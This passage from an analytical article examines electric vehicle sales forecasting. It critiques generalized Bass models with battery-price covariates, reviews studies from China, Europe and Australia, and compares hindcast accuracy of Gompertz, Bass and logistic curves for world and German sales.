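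Because $x$ depends on changes in price and not on its level, the model predicts that adoption slows as soon as the price stops falling, which is hard to believe. If prices had been falling by 15% a year and then levelled off, $x$ would drop from 1.3 to 1 and annual sales would immediately fall by 23%, even though prices would be at their lowest level yet.

### Why a steady price decline is invisible

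Suppose the price falls by the same percentage every year. Then $x$ is a constant, $c$, and the equation becomes

$$\frac{dF}{dt} = (cp+cqF)(1-F)$$

This is an ordinary Bass equation in which both coefficients are $c$ times larger. For example, if the price falls by 15% a year and the price coefficient is −2, $c$ is 1.3. With $p = 0.003$ and $q = 0.4$, the result is identical to a plain Bass curve with $p = 0.0039$ and $q = 0.52$. Sales peak 9.3 years after launch, compared with 12.1 years at constant prices.

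Sales data cannot show how much of this speed comes from price. A price coefficient of −4 with $p = 0.0024$ and $q = 0.325$ produces the same sales in every year as a coefficient of zero with $p = 0.0039$ and $q = 0.52$. Bass, Krishnan and Jain use this equivalence to explain why the original model fits so many products without using prices or advertising. It is another reason not to read a large $q$ as proof of imitation.

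A plain Bass forecast therefore implicitly assumes that prices will keep falling as they did in the data. If the price in the example stopped falling after six years, sales would peak in year 10.3, a year later than a plain curve fitted to those six years would predict.

The same difficulty arises with any covariate that follows a steady trend. In *A New Multivariate Product Growth Model*, Boswijk, Fok and Franses (2006) simulated sales from models in which adoption in one country influences adoption in another. For each model, they simulated 20 years of sales in two countries 1,000 times and fitted a separate Bass curve to each country. The separate curves reproduced the linked sales almost perfectly, because adoption in the neighbouring country rose along a similar S-curve. Estimating a covariate's effect requires years in which it departs from its trend.

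### Battery prices since 2010

The research firm BloombergNEF surveys battery prices every December. According to McKerracher, its head of clean transport, the average price of a lithium-ion pack fell from $1,474 per kilowatt-hour in 2010 to $108 in 2025, or about 16% a year. Prices have fallen much less steadily in recent years, by 20% in 2024 and 8% in 2025, according to Energy-Storage.news' *Li-ion battery pack prices fell 8% since last year* (2025). The firm expected a 3% fall to $105 in 2026, according to EVXL's *Global EV Battery Prices to Drop 3% in 2026, BloombergNEF Forecasts* (2025).

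The last column of the table shows what these changes would mean for the speed of adoption if the price coefficient were −2.

| Period | Pack price at end, dollars per kWh | Change in price | $x$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010–2025, yearly average | 108 | −16% | 1.32 |
| 2024 | 115 | −20% | 1.40 |
| 2025 | 108 | −8% | 1.16 |
| 2026 (forecast) | 105 | −3% | 1.06 |

If the coefficient and the forecast were right, adoption would be 24% slower in 2026 than in 2024 at the same level of adoption. A slowdown like this could let researchers estimate the coefficient, because the price has departed from its trend. World electric car sales weakened in early 2026, but American tax credits had recently expired and the whole car market was shrinking. Researchers cannot separate the effects of these changes from that of battery prices using sales data alone.

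The estimate also depends on which price series the researcher uses. The $108 average covers batteries for all purposes. Energy Central's *Lithium-ion battery pack prices fall to $108/kWh* gives $99 for electric vehicle packs, and McKerracher gives $84 for packs in China, where prices fell by 13% in 2025. The world average fell from $115 to $108, or 6%, but BloombergNEF's *Lithium-Ion Battery Pack Prices Fall to $108 Per Kilowatt-Hour* (2025) reports a fall of 8%, probably because the firm adjusts earlier prices for inflation. With a coefficient of −2, these three rates of decline give values of $x$ from 1.12 to 1.26 for the same year.

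A constant coefficient also implies that equal percentage changes in price have the same effect. For a car with a 75 kWh battery, a 15% fall from the 2010 price saved about $16,600, but a 15% fall from the 2025 price would save about $1,200. Buyers are unlikely to respond equally to both, so a coefficient estimated from the years when batteries were expensive will probably overstate the effect of further price cuts.

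### Letting prices change the ceiling

Many households that would never buy an electric car at one price might buy one at a lower price. Lilien and colleagues mention versions of the Bass model that allow for this by making the ceiling depend on price. A simple version is

$$M(P) = M_0\left(\frac{P}{P_0}\right)^{-e}$$

where $M_0$ is the ceiling at the starting price $P_0$. If $e$ is 1, halving the price doubles the ceiling. In the generalized Bass model, the same price cut would bring purchases forward without adding any buyers in the long run.

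The ceiling hardly affects sales while adoption is low, so early sales are little help in judging which of the two versions is right. The versions' forecasts differ most in later decades.

Extra parameters make the ceiling even harder to estimate. McManus and Senter fitted American hybrid sales with a model in which the number of potential buyers grows at a constant rate. None of its five parameters had a t-statistic above 0.07, so there was almost no support for any of the estimates, including the growth rate of 7.9% a year.

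Their preferred model avoids the problem by using a survey to estimate the effect of price. Households first become willing to consider a plug-in hybrid, a process that follows a Bass-type curve. Those willing to consider one then choose between it and a conventional car, and only this choice depends on price. About 45% would choose the plug-in hybrid at a price premium of $2,500, 32% at $5,000 and 14% at $10,000. Price therefore affects the plug-in hybrid's long-run market share as well as the path towards it.

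The published forecasts appear to exaggerate this effect. For 2015, they range from about 119,000 sales at the lowest premium to 4,700 at the highest, a ratio of 25. In the printed equations, early sales are nearly proportional to the odds of choosing a plug-in hybrid, and those odds are only five times as high at the lowest premium as at the highest. The forecast for the lowest premium is consistent with the equations, but the forecast for the highest is only about a fifth of what they imply. The percentages come from what people said they would buy before any plug-in hybrid was on sale.

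### Fits to American hybrids and the Moroccan market

McManus and Senter also fitted a generalized Bass model to cumulative hybrid sales up to 2008. Its covariates were the price premium of a hybrid over a conventional car and the saving in fuel cost per mile. Their equation follows a version of the model from Krishnan, Bass and Jain's *Optimal Pricing Strategy for New Products* (1999). The table compares the generalized model's t-statistics with those of the plain Bass curve.

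| Parameter | Plain Bass | Generalized Bass |
|---|---|---|
| Ceiling | 21.1 | 12.3 |
| $p$ | 10.2 | 0.6 |
| $q$ | 24.4 | 7.2 |
| Price premium | – | 0.7 |
| Fuel saving per mile | – | 0.6 |

Neither covariate has a measurable effect, and adding them makes the estimates of the other parameters much less precise, as happens when covariates and a time trend explain the same movement in sales. Adjusted R-squared also falls slightly, from 0.9996 to 0.9994.

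The report gives the fuel coefficient as −0.324 in one table and +0.324 in another. A positive coefficient would mean that larger savings speed up adoption. The t-statistic implies a standard error of about 0.54, so the data are compatible with either sign.

The price premium was 4.4% or 4.5% in every year from 2000 to 2005, then jumped to 22.2% and stayed there until 2008. The price coefficient therefore depends almost entirely on how sales changed around that jump. Its estimated value, −0.052, implies that a fivefold increase in the premium delayed adoption by only about one month. Nine years of sales with one large change in the premium are too little to show whether American buyers cared about price.

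For Morocco, Ayyadi and Maaroufi concluded more confidently that battery cost has a great effect on adoption and that cheaper batteries could accelerate it. They used a generalized Bass model with battery price as the covariate. Their time-only curves put the sales peak after 14 years.

Morocco is useful for such a study because its market is far too small for its sales to affect world battery prices, so any causal effect must be that of prices on sales. But Morocco had very few electric cars by 2018, and world battery prices had been falling for years. A short series of tiny sales and a declining price would show a strong association even if taxes, new models or charging stations had caused the growth. It is plausible for other reasons that cheaper batteries accelerate adoption, but the Moroccan data add little evidence.

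### The cost of owning an electric car in China

Because buyers compare whole cars rather than battery packs, *Electric Vehicle Sales Forecasting Model Considering Green Premium* (Li, Fan and Dong, 2023) uses the "green premium", the percentage by which an electric car costs more than a petrol car. The costs cover ten years of ownership and account for purchase price, taxes, subsidies, energy, maintenance and resale value.

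The lifetime cost of a long-range electric saloon was 5.71 yuan per kilometre in 2010, compared with 1.87 yuan for a petrol car, a premium of 205%. By 2021 the figures were 1.52 and 1.80 yuan, so the electric car was about 15% cheaper, even though it still cost 44% more to produce. The battery makes up 35–40% of an electric car's material cost. The four inputs with the greatest influence on the premium were the battery price, the purchase tax, the petrol price and the fuel consumption of petrol cars.

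Li and colleagues replaced the usual change in price with the level of the premium, $g(t)$:

$$x(t) = 1 + \beta\,g(t)$$

With a negative $\beta$, adoption stays faster than the baseline as long as electric cars are cheaper. This avoids the sudden slowdown that the usual model predicts when prices stop falling.

Fitted to 12 years of Chinese BEV sales, from 2010 to 2021, the model had an R-squared of 0.77, compared with 0.60 for the plain Bass curve. If both values describe the same unweighted data, the AIC falls by about 4.6 after the penalty for an extra parameter, which is better evidence for a covariate than the American fit provides. But the fitting procedure gave extra weight to the last four years, and no later sales were held back to test the forecasts. With so few observations, another variable that changed greatly over the same period, such as the number of charging stations, might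 have improved the fit as much.

The level form has its own weakness, which is that a very high initial premium limits the size of $\beta$. If $x$ multiplies the whole adoption rate, as in the generalized Bass model, sales in 2010 are positive only if $\beta$ is below 0.49 in absolute value. Even at that limit, $x$ would rise only from 1.08 in 2021 to 1.11 in 2030, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's conclusion that sales are highly sensitive to the premium. However, the printed equation has an unmatched bracket, so $x$ may multiply only the imitation term, which would allow a larger $\beta$.

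The printed ceiling of 21 million cars cannot be right either, because forecast cumulative sales reach about 54 million by 2030. The ceiling is based on 640 million vehicles, 40% of them electric and 80% of those battery electric, which gives 205 million, so the printed figure is probably too low by a factor of ten, by mistake. Even the larger ceiling depends on the number of vehicles in China more than doubling between 2021 and 2030.

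The forecast for annual BEV sales in 2030 is 10.77 million in the abstract and 10.97 million in the text, about 39% of the market. Unlike a plain Bass forecast, it depends on a forecast of the premium, which depends on government policy. Li and colleagues assumed that purchase subsidies and the tax exemption would both end after 2022, which would shrink the cost advantage from 14% in 2022 to 4% in 2023. The government later extended the tax exemption.

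### Expert scores for the Netherlands and Italy

Some factors that affect adoption, such as environmental awareness, have no obvious price or unit. For *Modeling the diffusion of Electric Vehicles by a robust explanation*, Bruni, Musso and Perboli (2025) asked 30 experts in each country to score 20 factors on a five-point scale from strongly negative to strongly positive. The factors included battery prices, charging points, purchase incentives and driving range. In this model, $p$, $q$ and the ceiling depend on the scores, so a better score can raise the number of eventual buyers as well as the speed of adoption.

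When only a few experts give scores, the average can vary a lot depending on who takes part. Bruni and colleagues replaced the average with a formula from extreme value theory that gives most weight to the lowest scores. In simulations based on German electric car adoption, errors in the scores changed the final level of adoption by 2.6% to 4.8% on average with this formula, compared with 10.7% to 12.6% with ordinary averaging. The simulations did not test whether the scores explain sales.

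For the Netherlands, the researchers first fitted a Bass curve to registrations from 2016 to 2021. The final model has a ceiling of 6.8 million cars and forecasts 2.26 million electric vehicles on the road in 2025 and 6.79 million in 2030. The paper reports a MAPE below 0.0001%, but this is the model's error against the fitted Bass curve, not against actual sales.

The forecast adds 4.5 million electric vehicles in five years, or about 900,000 a year, but the Dutch have recently bought fewer than half a million new cars of all kinds a year. The forecast exceeds the size of the car market because none of the model's twenty covariates limits annual sales.

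Bruni and colleagues then raised the scores to simulate policies. The table shows the change in the number of electric vehicles on the road.

| Scenario | Country | 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political incentives | Netherlands | +22.0% | +12.3% | +11.9% |
| Political incentives | Italy | +21.5% | +41.9% | +12.9% |
| Better technology | Netherlands | +10.6% | +6.2% | +5.9% |
| Better technology | Italy | +10.4% | +19.8% | +6.6% |

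The technology scenario combines a better score for battery prices with longer range, longer battery life, faster charging and higher efficiency, so it does not isolate the effect of price. In both countries, the incentives scenario has about twice the effect of the technology scenario. But it also raises the scores for purchase cost, charging cost, electricity price and environmental awareness, and much of the difference therefore comes from which scores each scenario changes.

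The Dutch curve is close to its ceiling by 2030, so faster adoption can add little after that, while the Italian curve is still climbing. A policy that speeds up adoption has its largest effect where the curve is steep, so the predicted date of that effect depends on the forecaster's estimate of the inflection point.

The model is less useful for deciding how large a policy should be. Raising all the economic scores by one point increased the Dutch fleet in 2025 by 11.9%, while raising them to the maximum, at least two points higher, increased it by 12.2%. A point on the scale is also hard to convert into euros of subsidy or a percentage change in battery prices.

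### Payback periods and time in Australia

Researchers at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, used to forecast electric vehicle sales from the payback period, with no time trend (Mediwaththe, Graham and Green, 2025, *Next-generation electric vehicle forecasting*). The payback period is the extra purchase cost of an electric vehicle divided by its yearly saving in running costs. A car that costs $12,000 more and saves $1,500 a year has a payback period of eight years.

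The sales share, $S$, followed a logistic curve in the payback period, $T$:

$$S(T) = \frac{1}{1+e^{a(T-b)}}$$

Two points determine $a$ and $b$. The first is today's share and payback period, and the second is the maximum share and the payback period at which it would occur. If the share is 10% at a payback period of eight years and 95% at zero, then $a$ is 0.64 and $b$ is 4.6 years, and halving the payback period to four years raises the share to 59%. In this model, adoption depends only on cost, and time has no separate effect.

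The method failed at long horizons. Expected cost reductions cut the payback period to zero within five to ten years, so the sales share reached its maximum early in forecasts that ran for 25 to 30 years. The curve also could not account for government sales targets, so the researchers replaced its results by hand to meet them. Essentially all the forecast values after 2030 were these replacements. The forecasts jumped in 2030 and again between the mid-2030s and the 2040s.

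The new method uses a flexible logistic curve in time, fitted for each postcode to three points:

- the current BEV sales share, in 2024–25
- the share needed in 2029–30 to meet national efficiency rules and state sales targets
- the final share, 91% to 97% for light vehicles, at some date between 2040 and 2050

Mediwaththe and colleagues compared the two methods and preferred the time-based one because its forecasts are smooth and meet the targets without manual changes. The forecasts are otherwise similar because both methods used the same information.

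This comparison does not show that time predicts sales better than payback periods do, because neither method was tested on a past period with known sales. Two of the three points on the new curve lie in the future and come from policy or assumption. The curve therefore meets the 2030 targets by construction and cannot show whether Australia might miss them. Its smoothness is not evidence of accuracy either, because sales in this market jump when subsidies or taxes change.

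The new method also needs some adjustment by hand. In some suburbs of the Australian Capital Territory, electric cars already make up more than 60% of medium-sized passenger car sales, which is above the 2030 targets, so the researchers raised the targets for those postcodes and lowered them elsewhere in the territory.

### Shocks, scenarios and prices that depend on sales

Covariates are most useful when something interrupts the trend. If the end of a subsidy raises the price buyers pay by 10% and the coefficient is −2, $x$ is 0.8 and sales that year are 20% lower than they would have been. A plain Bass curve can fit the drop only with a different $p$, $q$ or ceiling. The estimated ceiling may then be too low, as it was for American hybrids when the recession of 2008 reduced sales. The generalized model can account for the drop through price, without lowering the ceiling. The interruption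 also provides the departure from trend needed to estimate the coefficient.

The model still describes such shocks poorly. Buyers who know that a subsidy will end, as Germany's did at the end of 2023, may rush to buy beforehand, or delay if they expect a new one. An equation that contains only the current change in price cannot represent either response. In the following year, $x$ also returns to 1, even if cars remain 10% more expensive. Bruni and colleagues acknowledge that their own model may miss economic crises and unexpected policy reversals.

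A forecaster can also use covariates to compare scenarios. With the earlier values of $p$ and $q$ and a price coefficient of −2, sales peak after 11.0 years if prices fall by 5% a year and after 9.3 years if they fall by 15%. With a coefficient of −1, the peaks come after 11.6 and 10.6 years, so the gap between the scenarios shrinks from 1.7 years to one year. Lilien and colleagues recommend estimating $p$ and $q$ from data but setting the effects of price and advertising by managerial judgement. This is sensible when data are weak, but the gap between the scenarios then reflects the forecaster's judgement and is not a finding about the market.

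A covariate such as battery price must itself be forecast. If the 2023 price of $139 kept falling by 16% a year, it would reach about $82 in 2026, well below BloombergNEF's forecast of $105. In a generalized Bass model with a coefficient of −2, this gap shifts the adoption curve by only half a year. It matters more if price changes the ceiling. With $e$ equal to 1, the ceiling is about a fifth lower at $105 than at $82.

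Battery prices also depend partly on electric vehicle sales, because manufacturers cut costs as they gain experience and build larger factories. Suppose the price falls by 20% each time cumulative sales double. The yearly fall in price is then proportional to the growth rate of cumulative sales, and price drops out of the generalized Bass equation:

$$\frac{dF}{dt} = \frac{B(F)}{1-0.64\,B(F)/F}, \qquad B(F) = (p+qF)(1-F)$$

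The factor 0.64 combines the 20% fall per doubling with a price coefficient of −2. The right-hand side depends only on $F$, so the equation gives another S-curve that a forecaster could fit without price data. With $q = 0.4$ and a negligible $p$, the price effect raises early growth from 40% to 54% a year and moves the inflection point from 50% to 46% of the ceiling. To separate the price effect from imitation, a forecaster would need price changes that did not result from sales.

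If a researcher ignores this feedback, the estimated price coefficient can be too large, because rapid sales would have lowered the price in any case. Weak demand can also lower prices. BloombergNEF attributes the 2025 fall in battery prices partly to excess manufacturing capacity, so weak demand may have contributed to the fall. Falling prices would then coincide with disappointing sales, and the estimated effect of price would be too small. Sellers may also set prices according to the sales they expect, which would further complicate the estimate. Krishnan, Bass and Jain note that most earlier research advised companies to base their prices on sales growth, although actual prices rarely followed that pattern.

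Comparing countries could avoid some of these problems. Battery prices follow much the same path everywhere, but purchase taxes and subsidies change at different times and by different amounts. Langrené and colleagues describe a model from 1989 that estimates a separate ceiling for each country and lets $p$ and $q$ depend on national characteristics. A similar model with taxes and subsidies as covariates could compare countries in the same year, when battery prices are about the same for all of them. It would still need to account for governments that cut subsidies because sales are already high.

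## Forecasts from past years checked against what happened

In-sample fit does not reliably indicate forecast accuracy, so a better test of a curve is a hindcast, which fits it to earlier years and checks its forecasts against later ones. Domarchi and Cherchi compared published forecasts from many kinds of model with the recorded figures, but few studies have compared hindcasts from the Bass, Gompertz and logistic curves. *Suitable Growth Functions for the Electric Vehicle Market*, a June 2026 preprint, is the most extensive of these and tests ten growth functions.

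### Ten curves and 66 forecasts

The data are EV-Volumes' figures for cumulative sales of battery electric and plug-in hybrid vehicles from 2010 to 2025. The world total grew from about 6,500 to 82.0 million, and the German total from 144 to 4.44 million. For each year-end from 2014 to 2025, the author fitted every curve to the data up to that date by nonlinear least squares, then compared the curve's projections with the recorded totals up to 2025. The earliest fits use only five annual observations.

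The study fixed the ceilings at 2 billion vehicles for the world and 45 million for Germany in every fit, rather than estimating them. It made forecasts from eleven origins, 2014 to 2024. For each curve and market, data to 2014 give eleven forecasts, and the number falls by one with each later origin, to one forecast from data to 2024, for a total of 66.

With data to 2014, the forecasts of the world total for 2025 fell into three clusters:

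- The Bass curve gave 516 million vehicles and the logistic 905 million.
- The Gompertz curve and the generalised logistic (the Richards curve) gave 79 million, close to the true 82 million. This cluster also includes a second form of the Gompertz equation, which always gives the same forecasts.
- Five other functions, including the Weibull curve that engineers use for the lifetimes of components, gave about 15 million.

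The table shows the MAPE for one curve from the low cluster and for the four other curves. The in-sample errors exclude 2010 and 2011, when sales were very small.

| Curve | World, in-sample | World, forecasts | Germany, in-sample | Germany, forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gompertz | 17.5% | 16.0% | 28.3% | 34.3% |
| Generalised logistic | 8.1% | 15.1% | 28.2% | 34.4% |
| Weibull | 22.8% | 34.2% | 30.8% | 50.7% |
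| Bass | 13.6% | 70.1% | 46.6% | 54.5% |
| Logistic | 20.2% | 124.9% | 54.6% | 80.6% |

On the world data, the Bass curve had the second-lowest in-sample error of the ten functions but the second-highest forecast error. A researcher choosing between the Bass and Gompertz curves by in-sample MAPE would have picked Bass, whose forecast error was more than four times as large.

The author recommends the Gompertz curve because its forecasts were more stable, although the generalised logistic curve predicted the world total slightly better on MAPE, RMSE and AIC. Successive Gompertz forecasts for 2025 stayed between 50 and 82 million, while those of the generalised logistic ranged from 50 to 91 million. Planners have good reason to want stable forecasts, but stability does not guarantee accuracy.

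The errors of the Bass and logistic curves are not unusual for this market. The preprint cites a study by Srinivasan (2025) that applied two general-purpose methods to world sales from 2010 to 2023. An ARIMA model, which extrapolates a series from its own past values, predicted sales of 103 million electric vehicles in 2025, and a neural network predicted 7 million. Actual sales were 21.6 million.

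### How the ranking changes with the forecast origin

The errors behind these averages differ greatly between forecast origins. The next table shows how far each forecast for 2025 in the preprint's appendix was above or below the recorded total.

| Data to end of | World, Gompertz | World, Bass | World, logistic | Germany, Gompertz | Germany, Bass | Germany, logistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
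| 2014 | −4% | +529% | +1,004% | −41% | +267% | +487% |
| 2015 | −20% | +282% | +494% | −41% | +229% | +342% |
| 2016 | −31% | +134% | +227% | −56% | +45% | +102% |
| 2017 | −33% | +87% | +133% | −51% | +55% | +85% |
| 2018 | −27% | +79% | +103% | −53% | +14% | +30% |
| 2019 | −35% | +20% | +34% | −52% | −3% | +7% |
| 2020 | −39% | −6% | +3% | +7% | +163% | +164% |
| 2021 | −27% | +10% | +13% | +60% | +226% | +227% |
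| 2022 | −10% | +24% | +25% | +55% | +140% | +141% |
| 2023 | −1% | +21% | +21% | +31% | +62% | +63% |
| 2024 | +1% | +11% | +11% | +12% | +22% | +23% |

The Gompertz curve had the smallest error of the three from eight of the eleven starting points, both for the world and for Germany. For the world, the ranking reversed with data to 2019, 2020 or 2021. With data to the end of 2020, the logistic curve forecast 84 million vehicles and the Bass curve 77 million, while the Gompertz forecast of 50 million was nearly two-fifths too low. For Germany, the Bass curve was the most accurate with data to 2016, 2018 or 2019.

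The preprint emphasises that the Gompertz curve, fitted to data up to 2014, predicted the 2025 world total almost exactly. This was probably due largely to luck, because a forecast should normally improve as its target date approaches, and this one got worse as more data were added. With data up to 2020, it was 39% too low.

The rest of the 2014 forecast supports this. It gave 15.6 million vehicles for the end of 2020, 42% above the recorded 11.0 million. Its figure for 2024, 60.1 million, was close to the recorded 60.4 million because sales after 2020 grew much faster than the curve implied, which let the recorded total catch up.

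### What a very high ceiling tests

The world total rose from 0.04% of the assumed ceiling of 2 billion vehicles at the end of 2014 to 0.5% in 2020 and 4.1% in 2025. On a logistic curve, the factor $1-F$ therefore reduces the growth rate by at most 4.1% over the period of the data. The logistic curve was practically exponential, and so was the Bass curve once sales were large compared with its independent purchases, so the hindcast mostly tests the assumption in each curve about how quickly percentage growth slows.

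The growth in cumulative sales implied by three of the 2014 fits shows this. The growth rates for the logistic and Weibull curves are calculated from their 2025 forecasts.

| Growth of world cumulative sales | 2015 | 2020 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded | 76% | 42% | 36% |
| Logistic | 102% | 99% | 56% |
| Gompertz | 85% | 51% | 32% |
| Weibull | 63% | 29% | 19% |

On the logistic curve, the total would keep doubling every year until it approached the ceiling. Far below its ceiling, a Weibull curve rises as a power of the time since launch, here about the 2.7th, so its percentage growth fell too fast, roughly in inverse proportion to the market's age. The Gompertz curve lies between the two because its growth rate shrinks by a constant percentage each year, about 8% in this fit.

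Recorded growth fell from 63% in 2018 to 42% in 2019 and 2020, rebounded to 62% in 2021, then declined to 36% by 2025. These swings explain why the ranking reversed. A Gompertz curve fitted during the slump projected a further slowdown, but cumulative sales grew by an average of 49% a year over the next five years. The logistic curve's nearly constant growth happened to match that average. With data to 2022, which included the rebound, the same assumption of nearly constant growth made the logistic forecast 25% too high.

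The test therefore supports only the conclusion that percentage growth in this market has tended to fall while the market was still far below a ceiling of 2 billion. The Gompertz curve, unlike the logistic, allows for this. The test does not show that adoption will follow a Gompertz curve as it nears its ceiling, because the data do not cover that stage.

A better choice of ceiling could not have corrected the early logistic forecast. With the growth rate estimated from the data to 2014, a logistic curve would have reached 82 million in 2025 only with a ceiling of about 86 million. It would then have shown an almost saturated market when only about 5% of the world's cars were electric.

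### The check with a ceiling of 3 billion

The author repeated the world test for three of the curves with a ceiling of 3 billion vehicles. The forecast MAPE fell from 16.0% to 15.7% for the Gompertz curve and rose from 125% to 133% for the logistic. The author takes this as evidence that the results are robust.

The results hold under the higher ceiling, but this is a weak test because even in 2025 the world total was only 2.7% of that ceiling, so the logistic curve was still almost exponential. Estimating the ceilings from the data, as Dhakal and Min did for the world and Bonacina and colleagues did for Italy, would have been a harder test. Their curves were much too low within a few years, whereas the preprint's logistic curves were usually too high. The preprint's ranking therefore applies to curves with a ceiling near or above the size of the whole car fleet.

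Choosing a ceiling of 3 billion vehicles instead of 2 billion barely changes the hindcast but raises the 2050 forecast by about 600 million. With the 2 billion ceiling, the Gompertz curve fitted to data through 2025 reaches 74% of the ceiling by 2050, or about 1.5 billion vehicles. The author reports that the higher ceiling leaves the growth parameter almost unchanged and delays the inflection point by two years. This implies roughly 2.1 billion vehicles in 2050.

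The author concludes from the first of these forecasts that electric vehicles alone cannot bring cars to zero carbon by 2050. The hindcast gives that conclusion little support. The study also applies a ceiling on the number of vehicles in use to a series of cumulative sales. The author ignores scrapping because early sales were small. That is reasonable for the world up to 2025 but not for a forecast to 2050, when most of the electric cars sold so far will have left the road.

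### How the averages favour the Gompertz curve

The preprint's forecast errors are averages over all horizons from one to eleven years. The earliest origins count most because they have the most later years to forecast. The five origins from 2014 to 2018 account for 45 of the 66 forecasts.

Those origins also produced the largest misses. For both the Bass and the logistic curve, the 2025 forecast made with data to 2014 accounts for nearly half of the total squared error used to compute the RMSE. Percentage errors reduce this imbalance but don't remove it, since the 2025 forecasts from the first three origins are 3 of the 66 forecasts but make up about a fifth of the logistic curve's total percentage error.

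Splitting the world forecasts for 2025 into earlier and later origins gives a different picture.

| Average absolute error for 2025, world | Gompertz | Bass | Logistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data to 2014–2018 | 23% | 222% | 392% |
| Data to 2019–2024 | 19% | 15% | 18% |

From the later origins, the Bass curve was slightly more accurate on average than the Gompertz. This is weak evidence for the Bass curve, because the earlier and later origins were split at the point where the ranking reversed, and all the forecasts have the same target year. There is stronger evidence that the Gompertz curve avoided very large errors when data were scarce. Forecasters using a high ceiling should be much more wary of a logistic forecast when they have five years of data than when they have ten.

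Measuring errors in cumulative sales also makes the later forecasts look better than they were. With data to 2024, the Bass forecast of cumulative world sales by the end of 2025 was 11% too high, but it implied sales of 30.5 million electric vehicles in 2025 alone, 41% more than the recorded number. The Gompertz forecast was much closer, implying 22.1 million sales that year, 2% more than recorded.

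In Germany, even the Gompertz curve fails this check. Fitted to data up to 2024, it forecast a cumulative total for 2025 that was 12% above the recorded one. Reaching that total would have required sales of 1.42 million electric vehicles in 2025, but EV-Volumes counted 0.89 million.

### The effect of German subsidies

Germany is a useful second case because policy changed its sales sharply. EV-Volumes' totals imply sales of about 113,000 BEVs and PHEVs in 2019 and 400,000 in 2020. Sales reached 843,000 in 2022, which the preprint attributes to government subsidies. They fell to 714,000 in 2023, when the government reduced the subsidy and then abruptly ended it in December. In 2024 they fell again, to 584,000.

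The curves depend only on time, so the fits extended the faster growth from subsidised sales into later years. The table shows the German total for 2025 and the year of peak sales implied by each fit. The actual total in 2025 was 4.4 million.

| Data to end of | Gompertz, 2025 total | Gompertz, peak year | Logistic, 2025 total | Logistic, peak year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 2.1 million | 2039 | 4.7 million | 2030 |
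| 2020 | 4.7 million | 2032 | 11.7 million | 2027 |
| 2021 | 7.1 million | 2029 | 14.5 million | 2026 |
| 2022 | 6.9 million | 2029 | 10.7 million | 2027 |
| 2023 | 5.8 million | 2030 | 7.3 million | 2028 |
| 2024 | 5.0 million | 2032 | 5.5 million | 2030 |

Extending the data from 2019 to 2021 more than tripled the logistic and Gompertz forecasts and made the Gompertz peak ten years earlier. Extending the data to 2024 reversed more than nine-tenths of that increase in the logistic forecast and about two-fifths in the Gompertz forecast. The Bass forecasts from 2020 onwards are almost the same as the logistic ones.

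The most accurate forecasts in this period were accurate partly by chance. With data to 2019, the Bass curve forecast a total of 4.3 million vehicles for 2025, only 3% too low. A curve growing steadily towards that total would have reached about 0.8 million by the end of 2021, but the subsidy boom had pushed the recorded total to 1.4 million. The slump then brought the recorded total back close to the curve by 2025. The Gompertz forecast from 2020 was only 7% too high, also partly by chance, because one year of subsidised sales had more than doubled a forecast that was previously much too low.

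From 2021, the Gompertz curve had much smaller errors than the others because it projected a greater slowdown in growth. This suited a market in which subsidies had temporarily raised sales, but before 2020 the same tendency had made its forecasts about half the true total. The ranking of the curves for Germany therefore depends on when the subsidies began and ended, as well as on the curves' shapes.

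Sales have since recovered. Øvrebø (2026), in *Elbil-rekordene faller i Europa*, reports that Germans bought 99,389 BEVs in November 2026, 78% more than a year earlier. BEVs made up a record 38% of new cars that month, compared with 13.5% in 2024. A forecaster who refitted the curves at the end of 2024 would have used data from the slump and could not have predicted this recovery from them.

### A logistic forecast from 2018

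The preprint's logistic curves follow the data wherever they lead. A forecaster can also override a curve when its results become implausible. Rietmann, Hügler and Lieven (2020), in *Forecasting the trajectory of electric vehicle sales*, did this in a forecast for 26 countries based on sales from 2010 to 2018. They worked in three steps:

1. Fit a logistic curve to the total number of cars in each country to estimate a ceiling.
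2. Fit a second logistic curve to the number of electric vehicles, using the same ceiling.
3. Replace the second curve with a flatter one where it implied more electric car sales than the market could absorb.

In China, the first step gave a ceiling of 355 million cars. The second step implied sales of 33.5 million electric cars in 2025, but total car sales had never exceeded 24.7 million a year. The researchers therefore flattened the curve from 2021, which reduced the forecast for 2025 to 10.1 million.

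*Suitable Growth Functions for the Electric Vehicle Market* says the 2025 predictions of this study were more than two-thirds too high. The forecasts in its appendix do not support that description of the overall result.

| 2025 | Total, forecast | Total, recorded | Sales, forecast | Sales, recorded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26 countries | 71.5 million | 82.0 million (world) | 20.3 million | 21.6 million (world) |
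| Germany | 4.58 million | 4.44 million | 1.58 million | 0.89 million |
| Norway | 1.22 million | – | 156,000 | 175,000 |

The recorded totals are cumulative sales. The 26 countries had almost 99% of the world's electric vehicles in 2018, so the world figures are a reasonable comparison, even though other countries have bought many more since. The published forecast for 2025 was about 13% below the world total, and the forecasts for the years from 2020 were never more than 17% below it.

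The forecast for German sales was 78% too high. The forecast for the total number of vehicles was only 3% off, however, because the subsidy boom had added vehicles earlier than forecast.

Without the flattening, the overall forecast would have been far worse. The researchers also fitted an unadjusted logistic curve to all 26 countries together, with a ceiling of 1.2 billion vehicles. It reached 300 million in July 2026, which implies about 245 million at the end of 2025, three times the recorded number. The adjusted forecast was also closer to the recorded number than the preprint's curves with data to 2018, which gave 60 million for the Gompertz, 147 million for the Bass and 167 million for the logistic.

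Much of this success came from the forecasters' judgement. In the published forecast for China, annual sales grow by exactly 40%, 50%, 50%, 40% and 30% from 2021 to 2025. Rietmann and colleagues say they chose a more cautious scenario after China cut its incentives in 2019 and sales dropped. China makes up almost half of the forecast total for 2025, so the result supports limiting a curve to what the car market can absorb more than it supports the logistic curve itself.

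The researchers saw signs that the unadjusted curve was too steep. They refitted it to data ending in 2015, 2016, 2017 and 2018, and each extra year delayed the inflection point, by 17, 11 and then 4 months. They took the shrinking delays to mean that the results were stabilizing, and expected further delays of about four months a year. In the preprint's logistic fits, which have a higher ceiling, extending the data from 2018 to 2020 moved the inflection point from 2030 to 2033, a much larger delay.

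Forecasts also depend on how researchers fit the curve. For Germany, the flattening did not begin until after 2025, so the forecast of 4.58 million comes from an ordinary logistic curve. The preprint's logistic curve, which used EV-Volumes data for the same nine years, gave 5.79 million, about a quarter more. Its ceiling was slightly lower, which would reduce the forecast, so the difference probably comes from how the curves were fitted.

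### Norway, where the sales share is almost complete

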